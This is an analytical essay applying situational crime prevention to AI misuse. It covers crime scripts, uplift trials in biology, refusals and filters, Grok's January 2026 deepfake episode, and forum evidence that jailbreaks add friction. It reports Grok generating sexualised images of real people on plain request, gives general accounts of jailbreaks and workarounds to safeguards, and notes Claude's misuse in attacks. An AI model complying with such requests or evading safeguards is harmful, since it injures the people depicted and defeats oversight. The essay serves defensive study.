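# Situational crime prevention applied to AI misuse: choosing, combining and ranking layers of defence

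## What situational crime prevention is and how it maps onto AI misuse

Situational crime prevention aims to reduce crime by changing the settings in which people offend, rather than the people themselves. Its methods include door locks, airport baggage screening and ink tags that ruin a stolen coat, but not job schemes, therapy or longer prison sentences. It took shape in the 1970s at the Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department, where its main architect, Ronald Clarke, had studied young people who ran away from training schools. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, recalls that the schools' regimes explained the absconding better than the runaways' personalities and backgrounds did.

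The same approach can be applied to AI misuse, meaning the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. This excludes accidents and AI systems that act on their own. A developer can do little about a user's motives, but the developer, the web host, the payment processor and the laboratory supplier each control part of the setting in which the user operates. Each can therefore run a layer, which is a single defence, run by one party, that acts at one step of a misuse.

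### Clarke's definition

Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) defines the approach as measures that reduce opportunities for crime and meet three conditions. They must (1) aim at "highly specific forms of crime"; (2) manage or redesign the immediate environment, as systematically and permanently as possible; and (3) make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable "as judged by a wide range of offenders".

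The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. In Clarke's example, the researchers Poyner and Webb found that domestic burglary in a British city was at least two different crimes. Burglars who wanted cash or jewellery mostly worked on foot, in older houses near the centre. Burglars who wanted televisions drove out to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. Making suburban parking places easier to see would hinder the burglars who drove but not those on foot.

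By that standard, "AI misuse" is far too broad a target for prevention. It includes making a sexual deepfake (a fabricated sexual image of a real person) without consent, breaking into a computer network with AI help, and trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. The deepfake may require a phone, a photograph and a few minutes. The break-in requires a vulnerable network and repeated work with a capable model. The weapon requires materials, equipment and a good deal of time, and AI can supply only some of the knowledge. A measure that works against one may be useless against the others.

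The words "as judged by" also matter, because a hidden safeguard can block an attempt but does not discourage anyone from making one. Car makers once introduced radios that would not play in another car without a code, but thieves kept stealing them because they could not tell which radios had the feature. The makers then added a blinking light to identify those radios.

### Why settings should matter at all

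Clarke and Derek Cornish developed the underlying account of offenders, the rational choice perspective. It holds that people offend to get something (money, status, sex, excitement) and make decisions in the process, often crude ones, with little time and poor information. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* classes this as a very weak version of rational choice because it assumes very little rationality on the offender's part.

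Situational measures work at the margin. Suppose a person commits a crime when the expected reward *R* exceeds the expected effort *E* plus the expected risk *K*. A measure that adds *c* to the effort stops only those for whom *R* − *E* − *K* was between zero and *c*. That probably includes many people who would make a deepfake on a whim, but few who have already decided to build a weapon.

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, focuses less on the offender than on the occasion. A predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian in the same place at the same time. Cohen and Felson used this to explain why American burglary rose in the 1960s without assuming that Americans had become more inclined to steal. More homes stood empty during the day, and televisions had become light enough to carry.

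Clarke later proposed adding "crime facilitators" to the list, meaning tools such as cars, credit cards and guns. An AI model usually fits in this category. The requirement of a shared place needs loosening, since an online offender and his victim may never come near each other. They share a service instead, and whoever runs it can act as a guardian. *Situational crime prevention*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), applies this idea to cybercrime by counting internet providers and platform moderators as "place managers". Criminologists first used the term for people like shop assistants and car-park attendants, who keep an eye on a site while doing other work.

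### Five ways to reduce opportunity

Clarke's catalogue had twelve techniques in 1992 and sixteen in 1997. Cornish and Clarke's 2003 version has twenty-five, with five under each of five headings.

One way to prevent crime is to *raise the effort* it takes. Germany made steering-column locks compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the 1960s, and car theft fell and stayed down. An AI model that refuses to write a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into handing over money or a password) also raises the effort, provided the refusal holds up. Heiding and Lermen tested six models in 240 single-prompt interactions, and the resulting emails deceived 11% of their older volunteers. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, extends that work to longer conversations, because real adversaries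 do not stop at one request. It is harder to find out how much effort AI saves criminals in practice. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* mentions reports of criminals using models to get remote jobs under false identities and to profile victims, but notes that these reports do not always specify the model or how well its defences performed.

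*Raise the risk.* When New Jersey telephone companies introduced Caller-ID, obscene and annoying calls fell by about a quarter. An AI provider does something similar when it ties each account to a verified identity and reviews its logs.

One way to prevent a crime is to reduce its reward. The New York subway got rid of graffiti partly by cleaning carriages immediately, so that the painters never saw their work go by. Similarly, a platform that quickly takes down a sexual deepfake denies its maker an audience, though this does nothing to stop someone who wants the picture for private use.

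*Cut the provocation.* This heading was added later, after Richard Wortley argued that settings can prompt a crime as well as permit it. Football grounds keep rival fans in separate enclosures for this reason. Similarly, an advertising network can reject adverts for "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Such adverts can give the idea to people who weren't looking for it.

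Some shops try to *remove excuses* by putting up signs that read "Shoplifting is stealing". Clarke counts such a sign as situational prevention when it hangs in a shop with a theft problem, where people decide whether to steal, but not when it hangs on a school notice board. Similarly, an image tool could ask users, when they upload a photograph, whether the person in it has consented. Stating the same rule only in the terms of service would be more like hanging the sign on the school notice board.

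The main layers against AI misuse sort as follows.

| Layer | Ways it reduces opportunity | Who runs it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals and content filters | Effort; excuses, if the refusal states a rule | AI developer, or a firm that builds on the model | At the request |
| Identity checks and limits on access | Effort, risk | AI developer or host | Before use |
| Monitoring and account bans | Risk, effort | AI developer or host | During and after use |
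| Screening of chemical and DNA orders | Effort, risk | Laboratory suppliers | At the purchase of materials |
| Payment and hosting controls | Effort, reward | Payment processors, web hosts | When someone sets up or sells a harmful service |
| Advertising and app-store controls | Effort, provocation | Advertising networks, app stores | When a user looks for a tool or comes across one |
| Removal of posted images | Reward | Social platforms, search engines | After publication |
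| Software fixes and network security | Effort | Software makers, network owners | Before an attack |
| Criminal penalties and civil liability | Risk, excuses | Legislatures, police, courts | After the harm, though the threat comes earlier |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Clarke admits that his categories overlap, since anything that slows an offender down also gives others more time to catch him. Effort appears in most rows and provocation in only one.

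Penalties fit the situational approach least well. Clarke distinguishes situational measures from heavier punishment, arguing that offenders pay much more attention to the immediate chance of getting caught than to what a court may do later. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) likewise puts legal deterrence under a separate heading from making crime more difficult. Liability for firms works differently from penalties for offenders, because its main use may be to give firms a reason to run the other layers.

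### Blocked offenders and the British gas supply

The objection that a blocked offender will find another way applies to every row of that table. Displacement is the part of blocked crime that reappears at another place or time, against another target, with another tool or as another offence. Someone who is refused a deepfake by one image generator and makes the same one with a second has displaced the crime to another tool.

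Diffusion of benefits is a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that a measure covers. It would occur if news of bans at one AI company deterred people from trying to misuse other companies' models.

The classic evidence that removing an easy means can lower the total number of acts comes from suicide. In the 1950s British homes burned gas made from coal, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. To save money, not to prevent suicide, the gas industry switched first to gas made from oil and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. Clarke and Pat Mayhew published the figures for England and Wales in 1988, and Clarke reprints the yearly figures. The last column here is the difference between the other two.

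| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Clarke puts the fall in suicides at 35% between 1958 and 1977. By his own counts, the fall over that period was about 26%, and it reaches 35% only when measured from the peak in 1963 to the low in 1975. A 26% fall is still large, and its timing is good evidence that less toxic gas caused it. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides dropped in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell.

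Some people may have switched to other methods, but switching cannot explain most of the rise in deaths by other methods between 1958 and 1963. Those deaths rose by 685, while gas deaths fell by only 269. Between 1963 and 1975, gas deaths fell by 2,345 and deaths by other methods rose by 324. If all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, about one death in seven moved to another method. The true share could be higher if deaths by other methods would otherwise have fallen.

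Later work does find some switching. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* reports that Gunnell and colleagues re-analysed the trends by age and sex and found that drug overdoses among women and younger men partly offset the gain. The effect also varied by country. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that the overall suicide rate fell by 33% in England and Wales but by only 10% in Scotland, although gas suicides almost disappeared there.

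In their 1989 note *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew answer that suicides by other methods were rising in Scotland and the Netherlands for separate reasons, which masked the benefit. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt offer unemployment as a possible reason, since it correlated with non-gas suicides at +0.88 between 1955 and 1980. Two series that both drift upwards will correlate whatever the cause, so this makes the answer plausible but does not confirm it.

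AI adds a means where none existed, so the reverse case may be more instructive. *Suicide epidemics* covers 1919 to 1935, when gassing first became common in England and Wales. Among men, the rate of suicide by gassing rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods fell only from 21.0 to 20.1. The overall rate rose from 22.1 to 28.6, so nearly all of the increase in gassing deaths added to the total rather than replacing suicides by other methods.

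Clarke and Mayhew argued that if opportunity matters even to a decision as grave as suicide, it should matter more to crime, where motives are weaker. That seems right for AI misuse such as making a deepfake out of spite or boredom. It is less convincing for a gang that lives off computer intrusion, because Clarke stresses that a suicidal crisis often passes, whereas the gang's wish for income lasts.

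The gas case also had two features that AI lacks. No other method combined the same properties, and the supply changed for every household, so nobody could keep buying the old gas. When one company's model refuses a request, other companies' models remain available, as do open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an offender achieves with AI than with the next best means. If the next best means is another model of nearly the same ability, one company's refusal barely reduces what the offender can do.

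### Objections to the approach

Criminologists received situational crime prevention coldly, and decades later Clarke (2005) was still answering seven standard criticisms in *Seven Misconceptions of Situational Crime Prevention*. One concerns displacement. Two others, about root causes and personal freedom, bear directly on AI, as does a doubt he does not list, about whether offenders are rational.

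Many critics hold that situational crime prevention ignores root causes. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, was already aware of an early form of this complaint, that physical measures merely suppress an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion and perhaps more harmfully. One practical reply is that nobody knows how to make parents love their children more, while a lock works right away. The Police Foundation sees no need to choose between the two approaches, and lists work on trauma, skills and social connection alongside measures that make crime harder.

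The bolder part of the reply is that opportunity is itself a root cause. In experiments that Hartshorne and May published in 1928, many schoolchildren cheated on tests, lied about it and stole when they had the chance. Similarly, people who would never have learned to doctor a photograph may well make fake nudes if an app can do it in seconds. Easy access to chemistry advice seems much less likely to turn ordinary people into poisoners, so for weapons the argument has to rest on the practical reply alone.

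A second criticism is that offenders are not rational, because they are drunk, angry, deluded or fanatical. The usual answer is that the theory only requires offenders to respond somewhat to difficulty and risk, and that even determined offenders do. Aircraft hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15 after airports began screening passengers and bags in the early 1970s, and Clarke credits the screening with part of the fall.

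Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley have a better answer for the gravest cases, which is to take away a resource the offender needs. This works whatever he thinks or feels. For example, a supplier who refuses to ship a DNA order stops that sale whether or not the customer weighs up the risks and rewards. The customer may try elsewhere, and Clarke warns that where the stakes are high, offenders will test new defences and sometimes get through.

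The third criticism is that controls restrict everyone's freedom in order to stop a few offenders. Clarke replies that most measures are barely noticeable, and that when people object to one, another will often work instead. *Situational measures and mechanisms* adds that a threat to civil liberties is an objection to a particular application, not to the general approach. UNODC, however, warns that blocking or removing content may infringe human rights.

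These replies are weaker for AI than for cars. A steering lock takes each driver a second or two to use. A filter on questions about toxic chemicals will mostly affect students, farmers and worried parents, because they ask most of the questions, and an identity check removes anonymity from people who have good reasons to want it. Clarke's insistence on focusing on specific crimes helps somewhat, because the burden depends heavily on which step of a misuse the control targets. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA affects a limited number of laboratories, while filtering biology questions in a chatbot affects every student who uses it for biology homework.

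## Describing one misuse step by step

An analyst has to know what the offender must do to judge where a control will do the most good for the least nuisance. That means picking a single offence, far narrower than "AI misuse", and writing its crime script, an ordered list of the steps an offender must complete and what each step needs.

### How crime scripts work

Cornish borrowed the idea from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. Schank and Abelson had suggested that people know routines as something like a theatre script. In a restaurant, for instance, they enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish described crimes in the same way, with a general sequence that fits most of them: prepare, enter the setting, wait for the right conditions or create them, take the actions that lead up to the crime, commit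 it, deal with the aftermath and get out.

Working through a fixed sequence of steps makes gaps in the evidence easier to notice. In Cornish's example, professional car theft runs from the theft through concealment and disguise to marketing and disposal. Because their job was to identify stolen cars, police tended to study the disguise and paid less attention to information that might have prevented the thefts. AI companies similarly see what a user typed, but little of what the user did before or afterwards.

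Scripts can be general or specific. Theft of property includes robbery, which includes robbery from the person, which includes mugging on the subway. Cornish calls the most specific level a "track" and wants prevention to start there. He would begin with one real case and add others only if they resemble it. A joyrider and a thief who exports cars both steal cars, but the joyrider doesn't need a buyer, so checks at the docks won't affect him. Cornish also recommends collecting failed attempts, since they show which steps offenders find difficult.

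Ekblom and Gill (2015) argue in *Rewriting the Script* that the psychological foundation Cornish imported was unclear and too narrow. Whether offenders really carry scripts in their heads matters little for prevention, provided the steps are right. A script also doesn't have to be rigid. Cornish expected experienced offenders to have alternatives ready for the obstacles they can foresee, and beginners to have few.

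### Two chains written for AI

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. The offender first needs capabilities, some from AI (a model that can design a toxin) and some from elsewhere (the ingredients to make it). The misuse then causes harm, such as when people see a fake image. Finally, others respond, for example by prosecuting the offender. A control at one stage can also help at a later one. If a company can trace a text to the account that generated it, the police can begin their investigation with that account.

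*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes misuse as a chain of five links: development of an AI capability, its diffusion to users, harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. In its example, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to the recipient. The initial harm occurs when he gets into a company's confidential files, and the impact follows when he sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state. The company can hinder the use by making its staff's contact details harder to find, hinder the initial harm by training staff to recognise the emails, and limit the impact by planting false documents among the real ones.

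Neither chain can replace a crime script, because development and diffusion usually happen before a particular offender comes along, and the words "capabilities" and "use" cover nearly everything the offender then has to do. The chains are more useful for describing a developer's decision to release a model and the repair of the damage, which a script of the offender's own actions tends to leave out. Bernardi and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on developers alone. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more organisations will be able to do it, and some will release their models without safeguards.

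### Scripts for a deepfake, an intrusion and a weapon

"Sexual deepfake" is still too broad a category to describe step by step. A teenager who fakes a nude of a classmate for a group chat, a man who fakes one of his former partner to blackmail her, and a website that sells fakes of celebrities commit different offences, and only the website needs customers. The table covers the teenager's offence. For intrusion, it covers a group that breaks into a company's network to steal data and demand money, and for weapons, someone without laboratory training who works alone and tries to make a known biological agent.

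| Step | What the offender needs | Where AI helps | Who controls the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepfake:** find a tool | An app, website or open-weight image model | AI is the tool | App stores, advertising networks, search engines, web hosts |
| Get a photograph | A picture of the victim | Not needed | The victim and social platforms, weakly |
| Make the image | A few minutes, perhaps a payment | Does nearly all the work | The app's operator and payment processor; nobody, if the model runs on his own computer |
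| Share it | An account and an audience | Little | Social platforms, messaging services, the school |
| **Intrusion:** choose a target | Information about companies and their systems | Gathers and sorts it | The company, in part |
| Build or buy tools | Malicious software, servers | Writes and disguises software | AI developers, web hosts |
| Get in | A software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee | Finds flaws, writes emails | Software makers, the company |
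| Move through the network and take data | Working access to one machine after another | Suggests commands or runs them | The company |
| Collect the money | A victim who pays and a way to receive funds | Little | The victim, payment firms, police |
| **Weapon:** plan | Scientific knowledge | Explains and troubleshoots | AI developers, in part |
| Get materials and equipment | Supplies, money, somewhere to work | Can advise, but cannot deliver goods | Laboratory suppliers |
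| Make the agent | Practical skill, time, repeated attempts | Disputed | Hardly anyone, in a private laboratory |
| Use it | Access to victims | Planning at most | Police, security services |

A chokepoint is a step that most offenders must go through and that few suppliers control. Every deepfake needs a photograph, but getting one is not a chokepoint because classmates have usually posted plenty of themselves. Getting materials for a weapon looks much more like a chokepoint, which is the argument for screening DNA orders. In the intrusion script, the company under attack controls more steps than anyone else, but it is a different company each time, with different defences.

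Scripts this short are first drafts. Cornish would check them against offenders' accounts and failed attempts, and would probably split some of them further. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the AI Security Institute says it starts its own work similarly, by identifying "the critical stages where AI could amplify criminal success".

### Sorting the offenders

To predict whom a control will stop, it helps to ask what someone could do without AI, how many failures they would tolerate, and what else they could use instead. A control stops people who give up or have no other way to proceed.

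The teenager has plenty of other apps to try, but he may lose interest after a refusal or two. The would-be weapon maker probably won't give up, so a control stops him only if he runs out of alternatives. An extortion group is likely to have skill, patience and other tools, so restrictions on one AI model will mostly slow it down.

The largest public data set on such people comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques.

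About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malicious software, 65% used it to disguise files or code, and about 56% used it to collect data from a computer. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to another inside a network. On the whole, these offenders wanted more help with preparing attacks than with carrying them out.

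Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. A user's skill, which is part of the score, correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of it, accounting for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

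Users' requests were a better indicator of risk. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues say lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

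A sample of caught accounts has other limits. Anthropic chose these 832 from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail to classify them, so they cannot show how common misuse is or whether it is growing. Offenders who broke a job into innocent-looking requests are probably under-represented, and anyone who used only an open-weight model is missing. Few of the accounts used Claude for lateral movement, perhaps because the others did that work with different tools or never got into a network.

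The score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack would succeed. The analysis has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the same people would have managed without Claude. It also does not follow them after the ban, so it is unknown whether they kept trying or what alternatives they had.

### Measuring uplift

Suppose a share *a* of people complete a task with AI and a share *b* complete it with the next best means. Uplift can be measured as the difference, *a* − *b*, or the ratio, *a*/*b*. If AI raises the share from 1% to 4%, or from 60% to 63%, the difference is three percentage points in both cases, but the ratio is 4 in the first and 1.05 in the second.

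Researchers use the word loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because the word does not specify the study design, the exact quantity to estimate or even the direction of the effect. A usable figure needs a description of who did what and what the other group had instead.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind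 and OpenAI, ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. In cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

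The trial had too few successes to show whether AI made a difference. There were only nine in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the ratio at about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

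The results look very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

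This study was smaller, and its design was less uniform. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 others, who could program, typically did one task under one condition. Still, an effect this large is hard to attribute to the design. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

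*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Many people attribute the difference to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. If they are right, better models will not help novices much in the laboratory. Another possible explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice.

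In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. They found that only 29 people had both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt. The original coding had suggested that 56 chose the right materials, but many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people succeeded, the higher count made laboratory skill look like the obstacle. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

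That 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the people who got the plan right were perhaps more able. But the finding weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. However, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which would make sense if they needed to see how the work is done.

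A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would probably find more uplift, but nobody can yet say how much more. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers explains why such evidence arrives late. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It also covered only novices. Teams of experts who use AI to design something new may be a greater danger, and they are harder to recruit and test.

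### From uplift to controls

Uplift at one step matters only through its effect on the whole script. The chance that an offender completes all *n* steps is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the chance of completing that step after completing the ones before it. Suppose a three-step crime has chances of 50%, 10% and 50%. Then *P* is 2.5%. If AI doubles the middle figure to 20%, *P* doubles to 5%, and a control that takes away AI's help at that step brings it back to 2.5%.

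Now suppose the developer instead blocks AI's help at the first step, where AI gave no uplift. *P* stays at 5%, and every honest user with a similar question loses something. A step without uplift is therefore a poor place for an AI-specific control, though other kinds of control may work very well there. If a supplier at the first step turns away half of the offenders who would otherwise have got through, *P* falls to 2.5% with no change to the model.

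The formula leaves out people who would never have tried without AI, and it ignores the time that AI saves. Participants with AI in Hong and colleagues' trial mastered cell culture about six days sooner. The formula also describes only one script, while an outcome such as an epidemic can happen in many ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought that many such outbreaks would not begin with a novice using a chatbot.

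### Common errors

Too broad a category hides changes that matter for prevention. From the first half of Guru and colleagues' study to the second, the use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use for finding accounts on a network rose by 8.9%. A single figure for "AI cybercrime" might show almost no change. Better email filters would address phishing, but the work inside the network calls for tighter control of staff accounts and permissions.

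The most alarming case and the typical case need separate scripts. The highest-scoring user in Anthropic's data ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries, and had built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack by itself. Defenders who planned around that case would look for long chains of autonomous actions and might miss the far more common user who wants help with a piece of malicious software. But a script of the typical case can leave out the offender who does the most damage. The espionage script also needs regular revision as less skilled offenders pick up its methods.

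Leaving out the comparison with non-AI means can produce a true but misleading result. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four novices with chatbots completed the core tasks for making a virus in eight weeks, but so did five novices in the internet-only group. Without that second group, Hong and colleagues could have reported only the chatbot users' success.

For the teenager with the nudify app, by contrast, the uplift from AI as a whole is probably large, because without it he would have to learn to edit photographs convincingly, which few teenagers would bother to do. The uplift from any one app is much smaller if he can find another in a minute. An app store that removes a single app should therefore expect less benefit than one that removes the whole category.

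## Model refusals and content filters

An app store can affect whether the teenager finds a nudify app. Once he opens one, two more defences can affect whether it does what he asks. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they run separate filters that check its inputs and outputs.

### How refusals and filters work

Refusal training comes after a model has learned to produce text or images. The developer collects requests it wants the model to refuse, mixes in harmless ones that look similar, and rewards the model for refusing the former and helping with the latter. The model then has to generalise to requests it wasn't trained on, and it sometimes gets them wrong. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the model to answer a request the developer meant it to refuse.

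A filter, or classifier, is a separate system that scores text or images for signs of a particular harm. An input filter scores the request before the model answers, and an output filter scores the answer before the user sees it. An image service can check the wording of the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. The company sets the score at which the filter acts and decides what happens then.

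Developers can send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of blocking them. When the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With these filters on, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, although the underlying model is far more capable. Attackers still get some help, but little more than they could get before.

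OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, which include refusals, filters and a slower layer that checks for abuse after the event. Some of the filters check the model's internal activity, as well as its words, for signs of cyber abuse. A filter adds the most protection when it catches requests that the model's own training lets through, but it may not catch them.

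In Clarke's terms, refusals and content filters mostly raise effort, because the user has to spend time rephrasing, finding a jailbreak or switching to another tool. A refusal doesn't make the crime less rewarding, and it adds risk only if somebody reviews the logs. It may remove an excuse if it tells the user why the request is wrong. How much effort refusals add, and how many people they stop, are empirical questions.

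### Grok in January 2026

The best evidence on casual offenders comes from a natural experiment, a change that researchers could measure but did not arrange. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which belongs to the same company as the social platform X. In late 2025, X users could complete every step of the deepfake script with a single reply to a stranger's photograph, asking Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly.

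Such requests increased through December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. Some of these may have shown people who had consented or who weren't real, so the estimate is not a count of victims.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, gives a better idea of what people were asking Grok for. AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January without selecting for content. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of all the images showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not necessarily in minimal attire. Users didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok complied with plain requests.

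The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, collected 1,625 requests to Grok for abusive images during one hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok’d* reports that more than half used similar or repeated wording, which a simple filter could have blocked. CIR searched by keyword, so that share doesn't apply to Grok requests in general. Still, the near-identical wording suggests that people were copying requests they had seen, and that the public replies were a provocation.

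The restrictions came in stages. The table follows AI Forensics' timeline and measurements.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Elon Musk says people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as people who upload it |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok; Ofcom, the British regulator, opens an investigation into X |
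| 13–14 January | In a new sample, under 10% of images show people in minimal attire |
| 15 January | X announces measures to stop Grok on X from making intimate images of people |
| 20 January | Grok can still produce sexualised images of individuals |

The share of such images fell by more than four-fifths in about two weeks. X's users are unlikely to have lost interest in digitally undressing strangers that quickly, or to have first become interested in December. Determined users could already turn to nudification websites, so the change was in how easy the images were to make.

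The fall in the share of images showing people in minimal attire probably understates the fall in their number on X. Verified users made 22% of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making as many images as before and nobody subscribed to join them, the total would drop to 22% of its earlier level, and images of people in minimal attire to about 4% of theirs (0.22 × 10/53). The true figure depends on how many people subscribed, which AI Forensics doesn't report.

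It is harder to say which measure caused the drop. The second sample came after the paywall but before X announced its new measures. AI Forensics infers that X had already put some safeguards in place, which is plausible, because a paywall alone would change the *share* of such images only if paying users had different tastes. But press coverage and official investigations in the same fortnight may also have deterred some users.

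After the paywall went up on X, CIR found that anyone could still make nudified images on Grok's own website without logging in. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, often more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. Some users presumably moved from X to other versions of Grok, although they would have lost the instant public audience that was part of the reward. Neither organisation counted these users. The fall in misuse on X therefore overstates the total fall by however much misuse moved elsewhere.

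I still think the episode is good evidence that small obstacles matter to casual offenders. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok. Controls with workarounds that easy to find would hardly slow a determined offender, yet the share of sexualised images on X fell sharply within days.

### What cybercrime forums show

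People who break into computers for money have more reason to persist. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what such people tell each other about AI, using the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their keyword search found 97,895 threads started after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, up to December 2025.

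There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers sorted them by topic with software and then coded 3,203 by hand. They drew 300 of these at random and another 300 from across the software's topics. A small AI model had classified the remaining 2,603 as discussing AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant, and Hughes and colleagues warn that relying on those selections alone would have given a wholly misleading picture of the forums. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

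The researchers found that forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of safeguards and trained for crime. Sellers advertised these products and members asked for free access, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product conceded that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT.

Jailbreaks for mainstream models were easy to find at first. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, on which old jailbreaks keep working, but found these models slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of claims about AI, call this compelling evidence that guardrails add friction for novices.

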